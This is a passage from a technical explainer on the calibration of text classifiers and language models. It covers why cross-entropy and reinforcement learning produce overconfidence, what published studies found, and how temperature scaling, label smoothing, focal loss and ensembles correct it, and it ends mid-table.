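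BERT also has about 27 times as many parameters as ESIM. Xiao and colleagues found that roughly tripling an encoder's size usually improved calibration on shifted text and slightly worsened it on familiar text. Desai and Durrett's natural language inference results show the same pattern between ESIM and the transformers, so size might explain part of the difference. However, Xiao and colleagues compared only pre-trained transformers, and a small LSTM might respond differently to extra parameters.

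A model's confidence can keep changing during training after its accuracy has levelled off. Ulmer and colleagues followed DDU BERT and an LSTM during training on Danish. DDU BERT's tau on the tweets fell and then partly recovered, and the models with the least training data had the highest taus. A comparison between the families could therefore give different results after three passes over the data than after ten.

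The rule for choosing the final version of a model adds to this problem. Piccolo and colleagues kept the version with the best macro-F1 on validation data, which may not have the most accurate probabilities. If one study selects its transformer by accuracy and another selects its LSTM by log loss, their calibration errors differ partly because the selection rules differ.

Some models also failed to learn their task. Ulmer and colleagues left several out of the English results because training did not converge, and their Variational and Bayesian LSTMs labelled only 27% of Finnish words correctly. Yet the Bayesian LSTM had the lowest adaptive error of all the Finnish models, at 0.11. SNGP BERT had the lowest adaptive error on Danish, with an accuracy of 22%. A classifier that is usually wrong can have a low calibration error by giving low confidence to everything, so neither result is a reason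 to choose the model.

### A comparison that would isolate architecture

A fair test needs four models: a recurrent network and a transformer, each with and without pre-training. These invented calibration errors show why:

| | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Transformer | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The full table shows that pre-training reduced the error by 0.05 or 0.06 and that architecture made almost no difference. A researcher who compared only the recurrent network trained from scratch with the pre-trained transformer would find errors of 0.09 and 0.04, and might attribute the improvement to attention.

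The two factors can also interact. Stekel used the same kind of design to test whether encoders of 32 million parameters are more accurate when they read all the answer options together or one at a time. Reading them one at a time improved accuracy by 5.8 points when both versions started from a model that had learned to match queries with documents, but made no detectable difference when they started from an ordinary encoder. Testing only one starting point would have missed this interaction. Architecture might likewise affect calibration only in pre-trained models, or only in models trained from scratch.

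For recurrent networks and transformers, the comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Build a recurrent network and a transformer with about the same number of parameters and the same way of dividing text into tokens.
2. Pre-train a copy of each on the same text with the same task. Predicting the next token suits both designs. Predicting hidden words would require a recurrent network that reads in both directions.
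3. Fine-tune the pre-trained copies, and train the others from scratch, on the same labelled examples. Give each model the same number of attempts at finding good training settings.
4. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds, and save every model after each pass over the data.
5. Run all the saved models on the same familiar test set and on several shifted ones, and store every confidence and outcome.
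6. Compare the models at their best validation log loss, and again at points where their accuracy on familiar text is equal.

Models trained on the same amount of text, as in step 2, may still use different amounts of computing, because one design may need more operations per token. Stekel found that the advantage of reading options one at a time fell from 5.8 points at equal training steps to 2.8 points at roughly equal computing. A study of calibration should also report both comparisons.

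Training from scratch also requires a labelled dataset much larger than any that Ulmer and colleagues had. The MNLI training set, which has 392,702 sentence pairs in Xiao and colleagues' version, would be a more realistic choice.

Models matched for accuracy on familiar text may still differ in accuracy on shifted text. If the transformer is more accurate there, its lower ECE may again come from making fewer errors. The researchers should therefore report mean confidence and accuracy separately, so that readers can see which changed. They should also report AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions, and the number of errors with confidence above the planned threshold for automatic action.

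The differences may be small, so the test sets need to be large. Piccolo and colleagues compared systems with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test texts and recalculates the difference between two systems on the same sample. They kept copies of the same text together, since duplicates are not independent evidence. The same method would work for a difference in ECE. Resampling tends to inflate both models' ECE, but much of this cancels out in the difference when the models have similar accuracy and confidence.

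A statistically non-significant difference does not prove that two architectures are equally well calibrated. Piccolo and colleagues decided in advance that a macro-F1 difference below two points would be negligible. Even with 12,633 test texts, they could not establish that the best systems without task-specific training were equivalent to the fine-tuned encoders. If the true difference were zero, showing equivalence with 80% power would have required test sets about four to seven times as large. Researchers comparing architectures should likewise decide what difference in ECE is negligible, such as 0.01, and calculate the required sample size before they start.

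These comparisons also need to cover more than one or two tasks. In Piccolo and colleagues' study, the best systems without task-specific training and the fine-tuned encoders differed by only about one point in average macro-F1. On single datasets, however, the systems without task-specific training led by up to 16 points and trailed by up to 22. Desai and Durrett's calibration results also depended on the dataset. ESIM was better calibrated than both transformers on SNLI and TwitterPPDB, but worse on the other four test sets.

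## Why training makes wrong predictions confident

LSTMs and fine-tuned transformers usually learn from cross-entropy, which is log loss calculated on the training examples instead of the test set. Log loss favours true probabilities, but cross-entropy fits a network's confidence to the training examples. A network that is right on nearly all of these can be wrong on many new ones, so its confidence can be too high on new examples.

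### How the loss falls after accuracy stops rising

Overconfidence develops in four steps:

1. Early in training, the network labels many training examples wrongly. Correcting them lowers the loss sharply, so accuracy and confidence rise together.
2. After enough passes over the data, it labels nearly all of them correctly. The loss is still above zero because no probability is exactly 1.
3. The network can now lower the loss by enlarging its logits. For example, tripling the weights and offsets of the final layer triples every gap between logits without changing any label.
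4. The network uses the same weights on new texts, so its confidence rises there too, including on texts that it labels wrongly.

Suppose the housing office's spam filter has the same gap between its two logits on every message. It correctly labels all its training messages and, as in the worked example, 83.8% of new ones. The table shows the effect of increasing the gap from 2 to 6.

| Gap between logits | Confidence | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test log loss |
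|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 83.8% | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 83.8% | 0.666 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 83.8% | 0.974 |

The training loss falls by 98%, but test accuracy stays the same and the test loss more than doubles. The office blocks spam automatically when the confidence is above 0.95. All 162 errors in 1,000 new messages have a confidence below that level at a gap of 2, and above it at a gap of 4 or 6.

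The gap grows more slowly as it widens, because the slope of the training loss shrinks from 0.12 at a gap of 2 to 0.0025 at a gap of 6. But the slope never reaches zero, so a filter with no training errors can always lower its training loss by widening the gap. Training errors limit how far the gap grows, because widening it raises the loss on the misclassified messages. If 1% of the training messages were still wrong, the training loss would be lowest at a gap of 4.6, where confidence is 0.99. The test loss is lowest at a gap of 1.64, where confidence is 0.838. Cross-entropy therefore pushes confidence towards training accuracy, and the filter is overconfident on new messages if it is less accurate on them.

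### Evidence from image classifiers

Guo and colleagues described this mechanism in 2017 after comparing an old five-layer image classifier, LeNet, with a modern 110-layer one, a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet. The researchers then varied several features of such networks:

- **Depth.** Adding layers to a ResNet of fixed width raised its ECE substantially.
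- **Width.** Making each layer of a 14-layer ResNet wider had the same effect.
- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. Reducing it made a 110-layer ResNet less well calibrated. Increasing it kept improving calibration well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales values inside the network during training. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated.

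The weight decay result fits the mechanism most directly, because weight decay penalizes enlarging the logits through larger weights. Deeper and wider networks can fit the training set more completely, after which they can reduce the loss mainly by raising confidence.

Guo and colleagues also tracked a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100. Test error and test log loss both fell when the researchers cut the learning rate after 250 passes over the data. For the rest of training, log loss rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Anyone who chose the most accurate version would therefore have picked one with worse probabilities than an earlier version.

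The researchers do not claim to have proved what causes miscalibration. The experiments also used only images, so the results may not hold for fine-tuned text classifiers.

### Six influences on fine-tuned text classifiers

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, using RoBERTa and T5, a transformer that generates its answer as text. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), performed natural language inference (MNLI), and sorted news articles (AG News) and Yahoo questions by topic. They learned to fill a blank in a sentence such as "It was ___" with a label word such as "good" or "bad". The researchers measured ECE, as well as mean confidence for right and wrong predictions separately.

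They examined six factors:

- the difficulty of the dataset;
- the number of labelled examples, from none to 1,024 per class, or 8,192 for MNLI;
- the number of training steps;
- the number of parameters that fine-tuning could change;
- the size of the model, up to 3 billion parameters for T5;
- whether the model had any pre-training.

Each factor affected how closely a model fitted its training data. Chen and colleagues describe two states. In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE falls or rises depending on which rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy hardly changes but confidence keeps rising, so ECE rises too.

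They found both patterns when they varied the number of trainable parameters. When they trained only a few vectors added to the input, adding more vectors raised accuracy and confidence at nearly the same rate, and ECE fell. When they instead trained small layers inserted into the network, widening the layers raised confidence but barely improved accuracy, so ECE rose.

Confidence in wrong predictions rose in both states. The one exception to the general rise in confidence was T5, whose average confidence fell at first as it received more labelled examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa's mean confidence in its wrong predictions was 87% on MNLI, 91% on Amazon food reviews and 93% on toxic comment detection. T5's was between 82% and 84% on the same three tasks.

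RoBERTa was also highly confident on meaningless text. After training on film reviews, its mean confidence was 98% on real reviews and 96% on strings of 20 random words.

Higher confidence in wrong predictions does not by itself prove miscalibration. A filter that labels 100 messages at 0.80 confidence and gets 20 wrong is perfectly calibrated. So is a better filter that labels them at 0.95 and gets five wrong, although its mean confidence in errors is higher. The evidence of miscalibration is stronger in the over-fitted state, where confidence rises without a matching gain in accuracy. Mean confidence in errors is still useful to an office that acts on predictions above 0.90 without review, because the better filter would make five errors above that threshold and the other would make none.

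The ECE figures for film reviews should also be read with some caution. Chen and colleagues used 100 equal-mass bins on a test set of only 872 sentences, so each bin holds about nine predictions and chance inflates the ECE.

### Whether size and pre-training improve calibration

Chen and colleagues cite Srivastava and colleagues (2022) for the claim that larger models are better calibrated, and Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) for the claim that pre-training improves calibration. They argue that neither claim holds in general.

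To test the effect of pre-training, the researchers compared pre-trained RoBERTa and T5 with the same transformers trained from random weights. They also tested a bidirectional LSTM and two simple models based on word counts. One used plain counts (a bag of words), and the other gave less weight to words that appear in many texts. These models cover three of the four combinations needed to separate the effects of architecture and pre-training, missing only a pre-trained recurrent network.

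Pre-training lowered ECE on film reviews and news but barely changed it on MNLI and Yahoo. It consistently raised confidence in wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues report these results in bar charts without exact values, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

Model size had similarly mixed effects. Larger versions of T5 had lower ECEs on film reviews and MNLI, where they were also substantially more accurate. On Yahoo, accuracy plateaued, and larger versions of both T5 and RoBERTa had higher ECEs.

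Chen and colleagues reconcile their results with the earlier claims in two ways. The first is that Srivastava and colleagues tested models on BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tasks on which accuracy still had plenty of room to improve. Suppose a larger model raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and mean confidence from 80% to 88%. If both models are overconfident in every bin, ECE falls from 20 points to 13. If a still larger model is also overconfident in every bin and has the same accuracy but a mean confidence of 95%, ECE returns to 20. Researchers who tested only the first two models would conclude that size improves calibration.

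Second, the earlier studies did not measure confidence in wrong predictions, which can rise while ECE falls. This happened in Chen and colleagues' own results when they trained RoBERTa on a deliberately difficult sentiment dataset and tested it on easier Amazon reviews. Accuracy was higher on the Amazon reviews than on the difficult dataset (85.5% compared with 78.6%) and ECE was lower (12.5% compared with 17.1%), but mean confidence in wrong predictions was also higher (92% compared with 88%).

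This explanation also fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that a larger encoder usually improved calibration on shifted data but not on familiar data. Accuracy on the familiar data may have been close to its ceiling, leaving a larger model less room to improve than on the shifted data.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a feature that often accompanies a label in the training data but does not determine it. If most training messages containing "payment link" were scams, training could lower the spam filter's loss by making that phrase strongly raise the spam score. The filter would then be confident and usually right on similar messages, but confidently wrong on the message from the tenant who asked for the payment link. A test set from the same source would not expose the problem, because the phrase would predict spam equally well there.

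Chen and colleagues took a T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on such shortcuts. For example, "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer" share every word, but neither follows from the other. The model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on MNLI to 55% on HANS, where guessing would give about 50%, but its mean confidence fell only from 95% to 92%.

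Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, investigated whether a low ECE is a sign that a model avoids shortcuts. They fine-tuned five transformers on eight datasets, four with two classes and four with more, and looked for shortcuts in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction, and keep the three most influential tokens.
2. Measure how strongly each token is associated with each label in the dataset, and list the top 5% of tokens for each label.
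3. Count the prediction as a shortcut if its influential tokens are also on the list for the predicted label.

By this definition, the models used shortcuts in between 51% and 97% of predictions. Bihani and Rayz conclude that models with lower ECEs relied more on shortcuts. In their account, BERT and RoBERTa used more shortcuts than DeBERTa and BART and appeared better calibrated.

#### A likely error in the two-class results

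The published numbers cast doubt on this conclusion. Bihani and Rayz report the share of shortcut predictions and the ratio of F1, their measure of accuracy, to that share. Multiplying the two gives F1. The table shows the results for SST-2 and a dataset of ironic tweets, which both have two classes.

| Model | F1, SST-2 | ECE, SST-2 | F1, irony | ECE, irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
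| BERT | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| BART | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A two-class model with about 95% accuracy could have an ECE of 0.47 only if its confidence was close to the minimum of 0.5 on almost every text, which is implausible for a fine-tuned DeBERTa. The ECE was more likely computed with the mistake described earlier, which compares the positive-class probability with whether the predicted label was right. With two equally common labels and 95% accuracy, that mistake would give an ECE of 0.45 for a perfectly calibrated model and 0.50 for a model that was always completely confident.

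The mistake would also make better classifiers appear worse calibrated, and ECE does rise with F1 in both datasets. It would also explain why Bihani and Rayz found that fine-tuning made calibration worse on SST-2. The multi-class results look normal by comparison, with 19 of the 20 ECEs between 0.01 and 0.11 and the other, BERT's on a question-sorting task, at 0.39. That the mistake was made is an inference from the published table, since the paper gives the standard formula for ECE.

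If the inference is correct, the ranking of the models by calibration is unreliable. On the four multi-class tasks, BERT and RoBERTa have the highest average ECEs, not the lowest, although one dataset accounts for most of BERT's average. The shortcut figures do not clearly support the claim either, since shortcuts account for an average of 80% of RoBERTa's predictions and 83% of DeBERTa's across all eight datasets.

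A low ECE does not show that a model avoids shortcuts. On AG News, which has four classes, all five models had an ECE of 0.01 even though shortcuts accounted for 92% to 97% of their predictions. But the method also counts sensible evidence as a shortcut, such as the word "awesome" in a positive review, so these percentages probably overstate how often the models relied on misleading cues.

### Why supervised fine-tuning can preserve calibration

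Research on large language models helps explain when cross-entropy leads to overconfidence. Developers usually pre-train these models with cross-entropy, then train them further in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning applies cross-entropy to example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and increases the probability of those that earn a high reward.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, link calibration to small improvements in the loss. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 in each of a group of yes-or-no answers but gets only 60% of them right. Its average log loss on the group is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 0.6 would reduce that to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss on the test distribution. They assume, with only partial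 proof, that cross-entropy training finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn.

Classifiers such as BERT also learn from cross-entropy, so their overconfidence seems to contradict this theory. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas people who train classifiers care mainly about accuracy and often continue after the held-out loss has started to rise. In the spam filter example, stopping at a gap of 2 leaves confidence about 4 points above accuracy, while continuing to a gap of 6 leaves it 16 points above.

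In more than 650 tests, the researchers asked models each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all models with only pre-training were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Many models with further training were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

The pre-trained and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B were both better calibrated than a third version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Like reinforcement learning, it lacks cross-entropy's incentive to match the true probabilities, although it is not strictly reinforcement learning.

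### Why reinforcement learning can break calibration

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one favours certainty. Suppose a model meets many questions that it can't tell apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. If it chooses A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The reward is highest when q is 1, so the model should always choose A. It would then be completely confident but right only 60% of the time. Cross-entropy would be lowest at q = 0.6, where the model would be calibrated. *Reaching Beyond the Mode (2026)* makes the related point that such rewards encourage a model to guess when it is uncertain.

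Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The average reward is the total probability of the right responses, so a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on one of them. They state that every optimal solution must do this, but that is true only if there is a single right response. If there are several, the model can divide its probability among them and earn the same reward.

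They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On the AIME24 mathematics competition, training raised mean confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These results come from only 30 problems, each repeated eight times, which provides less evidence than 240 different problems would.

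Reinforcement learning can also make confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that this happened steadily during GRPO, even as accuracy improved.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the training methods more directly in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data for 1,600 steps each. The table shows averages over seven tasks, including news classification.

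| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration and separation by far the most. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but only DPO's AUROC was worse than the starting model's. ECE fell slightly with both methods, which they attribute to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that further training of this kind failed to repair calibration, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the original problem. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, which probably helped supervised fine-tuning.

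### When supervised fine-tuning also causes overconfidence

Other studies have found that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports that the calibration of open models deteriorated significantly after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration.

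Comparisons of finished models often can't show which training method caused overconfidence. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that pre-trained models were well calibrated on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and that their further-trained versions were overconfident. But those versions were trained with a mixture of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO.

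*BaseCal* (2026) lists several explanations that researchers have proposed, including biased rewards, forgetting and overlap between the fine-tuning data and the pre-training text. Overlap would fit the mechanism in the spam filter example. If a model has already learned the answers in its fine-tuning data during pre-training, it can reduce its loss mainly by becoming more confident.

The number of passes over the training data also affects how well confidence reflects quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well language models' confidence ranked their outputs by quality after each of ten fine-tuning passes. The score was 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, and a single extra pass could reduce it by as much as 0.29. The best way of calculating confidence also changed with the number of passes.

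These findings are compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only if training reaches a low loss on data similar to what the model will process in use. Fine-tuning on a small or unrepresentative dataset for many passes does not meet that condition, whether the model is a large language model, BERT or an LSTM. The housing office could watch for the problem by recording accuracy and log loss on held-out messages after every pass. If log loss rises while accuracy stays level, further training is making the filter more confident in its wrong predictions without reducing how often they occur.

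## Correcting a classifier's confidence

The housing office's filter has a mean confidence of 98% in its top confidence bin but is right on 92% of the messages there. The correction that takes the least computation rescales the trained network's logits without retraining it. Methods that take more computation change the training, average several sets of predictions, or train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. Many of these methods bring confidence closer to accuracy on text similar to the training data, but few make confidence better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

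### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a text's logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. The new confidence is

q = largest value of softmax(z_1/T, …, z_K/T).

A temperature T above 1 evens out the probabilities and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T grows, every probability approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The predicted label stays the same at any temperature, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which one is largest.

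To fit T, the tester takes these steps:

1. Set aside labelled messages that the network did not see in training, and divide them into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Run the network once on the fitting set and save the logits.
3. Calculate the log loss on the fitting set for different values of T, and keep the value with the lowest loss.
4. Measure the ECE of the rescaled confidence on the test set.

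Temperature scaling leaves the network's own parameters fixed. Guo and colleagues, who proposed it for calibration, found the best temperature in ten steps of a standard search, which took a fraction of a second.

In the worked example, a confidence of 0.98 corresponds to a gap of 3.89 between the two logits. Dividing the gap by a temperature of 1.6 reduces it to 2.43, which gives a confidence of 0.92. The table applies the same calculation to every bin, treating each prediction as if it had its bin's mean confidence.

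| Original confidence | Confidence at T = 1.6 | Accuracy | New gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 20 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.03 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 35 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 52 |

ECE falls from 0.064 to about 0.008, and log loss falls from 0.436 to 0.396. A temperature of 2.5 would be too high and give a log loss of 0.425. Log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.58.

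The ECE of 0.008 is optimistic because it was measured on the same messages used to fit T. Even a perfectly calibrated filter with these new confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.02 on a fresh test of 1,000 messages, purely by chance.

Fitting a single number takes relatively little data. With 1,000 messages, an approximate 95% interval for the filter's temperature is 1.4 to 1.8. With 100 messages in the same proportions, the interval would be 1.2 to 2.4.

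### What a temperature leaves unchanged

With two classes, temperature scaling keeps all predictions in the same order of confidence. The filter's AUROC therefore stays at 0.71, and the same 52 errors remain in its most confident group. Mean confidence in wrong predictions falls from 0.80 to 0.74, but mean confidence in correct predictions falls by almost the same amount, from 0.91 to 0.85.

The score for the tenant's message about the payment link drops from 0.97 to 0.90. The office blocks messages that score above 0.95, so this one would now get through. But most real spam would get through too, since only messages that originally scored above 0.991 remain above 0.95. If the office lowered its threshold to 0.863 to block as many messages as before, the filter would block the tenant's message again.

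Temperature scaling also cannot help if accuracy falls as confidence rises. In the earlier example of a split top bin, the filter was right on every message at 0.96 but on only 84% of those close to 1.00. The filter would still be more confident about the second group at every temperature.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, temperature scaling still preserves every predicted label but can change how predictions rank by confidence. Suppose the office's topic classifier has ten topics. In one message, the leading topic is 1.5 logits ahead of a single rival and far ahead of the other eight, which gives a confidence of 0.82. In another, the leading topic is 4 logits ahead of all nine rivals, which gives 0.86. At T = 2, these confidences fall to 0.68 and 0.45, reversing their order, because the nine weak rivals together gain more probability than the one strong rival does.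 AUROC can therefore rise or fall, so the tester should recalculate it after scaling.

A single temperature also cannot correct classes that are miscalibrated in opposite directions. The topic classifier described earlier gave 0.9 confidence to predictions of both "repairs" and "complaints", but was right on 99% of the first and 81% of the second. Lowering its confidence would improve calibration for "complaints" and worsen it for "repairs".

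Vector scaling addresses this by giving each class its own multiplier and offset, so K classes require fitting 2K parameters. Matrix scaling also lets each class's new logit depend on all the old ones, which requires K² + K parameters, or 420 for 20 classes.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling is an older method for two classes. If s is the spam logit minus the genuine logit, the corrected spam probability is

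P(spam) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))).

The tester fits a and b by minimising log loss on held-out messages. Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The offset b shifts every message's score towards one label, which helps when a filter predicts "spam" too readily but not "genuine". This shift can also change labels. With a = 0.625 and b = −0.3, a message's spam probability drops from 0.55 to 0.46, so its label changes to "genuine".

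Isotonic regression assumes only that the true probability never falls as the score rises. It divides the scale into steps and gives each step the value that minimises squared error. The filter's accuracy never falls from one bin to the next, so isotonic regression on the bins would replace each bin's mean confidence with the bin's accuracy. Suppose instead that the filter had been right on 32 of 50 messages in the lowest bin and 40 of 70 in the next. Accuracy would then fall from 0.64 to 0.57, so the method would merge the two bins and give all 120 messages a confidence of 0.60.

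With this flexibility, isotonic regression can correct overconfidence in one part of the scale and underconfidence in another. But with few messages, it also fits chance variation. It also gives all scores within a step the same value, which discards any useful ranking among them. Histogram binning is a simpler method that fixes the bins in advance and replaces each score with the rate observed in its bin.

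Guo and colleagues compared these methods on four text classifiers. The table shows ECE as a percentage.

| Network and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic | Histogram | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeLSTM, two sentiment classes | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| TreeLSTM, five sentiment grades | 6.71 | 2.56 | 1.65 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| Averaging network, 20 news topics | 8.02 | 4.11 | 5.52 | 3.60 | 9.10 |
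| Averaging network, eight Reuters topics | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.75 | 1.58 |

For the TreeLSTM, all the methods removed most of the calibration error. The differences between the methods are too small to rank them on test sets of this size. On Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated, all four methods raised the ECE slightly.

Matrix scaling made the 20-topic classifier worse, probably because it had to fit 420 parameters to 2,259 validation documents. On an image task with 100 classes, it raised one network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. With more than two classes, isotonic regression and histogram binning correct each class's probability separately and then rescale the results to add to 1. This can change the predicted label, and Guo and colleagues found it tended to reduce accuracy.

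### Label smoothing and focal loss

Changing the loss can weaken cross-entropy's incentive to keep raising confidence, but requires training the network again. It adds no cost to later predictions.

Label smoothing changes the training targets. In Desai and Durrett's version, the correct label gets a target probability of 1 − α and the others share α equally. With α = 0.1 and three classes, the targets are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 instead of 1, 0 and 0, so training no longer rewards confidence above 0.9.

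Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true label:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p),

where p is the probability of the true label and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.9. The network therefore gains almost nothing by raising a correct prediction from 0.9 to 0.99.

Label smoothing and focal loss both counter overconfidence by biasing predictions toward lower confidence. Suppose a spam filter cannot distinguish between the messages in a group, and 90% of them are spam. The predicted spam probability that minimizes the loss is 0.90 for cross-entropy, 0.82 for label smoothing with α = 0.1, and about 0.65 for focal loss with γ = 3. On new data, this bias may cancel the overconfidence caused by overfitting, or it may make the classifier underconfident.

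Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with five losses. Label smoothing, focal loss and a loss that penalises calibration error directly all calibrated it better than cross-entropy or squared error. They recommend focal loss, partly because it gave the clearest drop in confidence on unfamiliar text.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing under shift

Desai and Durrett compared temperature scaling with label smoothing on the three pairs of familiar and shifted test sets described earlier. The table gives ECE in percentage points. The "Smoothed" models used label smoothing with α = 0.1 and no temperature scaling.

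| Test set | BERT | BERT, scaled | BERT, smoothed | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | RoBERTa, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 0.97 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 0.85 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI, shifted | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| TwitterPPDB, shifted | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
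| HellaSWAG, shifted | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

On in-domain text, temperature scaling cut calibration error by more than half in every case, while label smoothing made it two to five times as large. These models were only slightly overconfident, so smoothing probably overcorrected them.

Desai and Durrett conclude that label smoothing is generally more effective on shifted text, but temperature scaling had the lower calibration error in three of the six shifted comparisons, including both on MNLI. Label smoothing had a large advantage on HellaSWAG, where accuracy was only 34% to 42% and a less confident model was bound to do better. Which method is better therefore depends on how far accuracy falls, which the tester can't know without labelled examples of the new text.

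The paper doesn't make clear which temperatures it used for the shifted sets. It describes fitting T on familiar data, but a table also lists separate values for the shifted sets, including 3.61 for BERT on HellaSWAG. A temperature that high would have changed BERT's HellaSWAG calibration error far more than from 12.62 to 12.83, so the shifted results probably use the temperatures from familiar data, which is the realistic test. The higher values in the table suggest how much more correction confidence needed on the shifted sets.

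Adding temperature scaling to the smoothed models raised their error on familiar text in all six cases, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. A temperature that minimises ordinary log loss on similar data should rarely increase the error. Fitting the temperature to smoothed targets could explain the increase, so the result is only weak evidence against combining the two methods.

Chen and colleagues found the same limit on a more extreme shift. They trained T5 on MNLI and tested it on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models. Accuracy was 31% and mean confidence was 86%. Temperature scaling lowered confidence to 75%, but the ECE was still 44 points.

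### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. If five copies of a spam filter give a message spam probabilities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.35 and 0.30, the average is 0.71, so their disagreement lowers the confidence. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can lower the confidence on one message without changing it on the others. Training and running five copies takes five times as much computation.

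Monte Carlo dropout, which Variational BERT also uses, averages the predictions from several runs of one network with random parts switched off. It adds no training computation if the network already uses dropout, as BERT does, but ten runs require about ten times as much computation for each prediction.

Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on their five encoders, using five networks per ensemble and ten dropout runs. Temperature scaling lowered ECE most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout and then ensembles. A fourth method, which replaces the final layer's fixed weights with probability distributions and averages 50 runs through that layer, raised ECE. The improvements were generally larger on shifted text.

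Ensembles may have done less well than in earlier studies because all the members started from the same pre-trained weights. Only the small classification layer began with different random values, so the members tended to make the same mistakes. An LSTM ensemble trained from scratch does not have this limitation, although it may be less accurate.

Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, ranked the two averaging methods the other way round. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews (SST-2), news topics (20 Newsgroups) and types of question (TREC), using either 10% or all of the training data. Their results for the first two tasks, as ECE percentages, were:

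| Task and training data | Uncorrected | Dropout | Ensemble |
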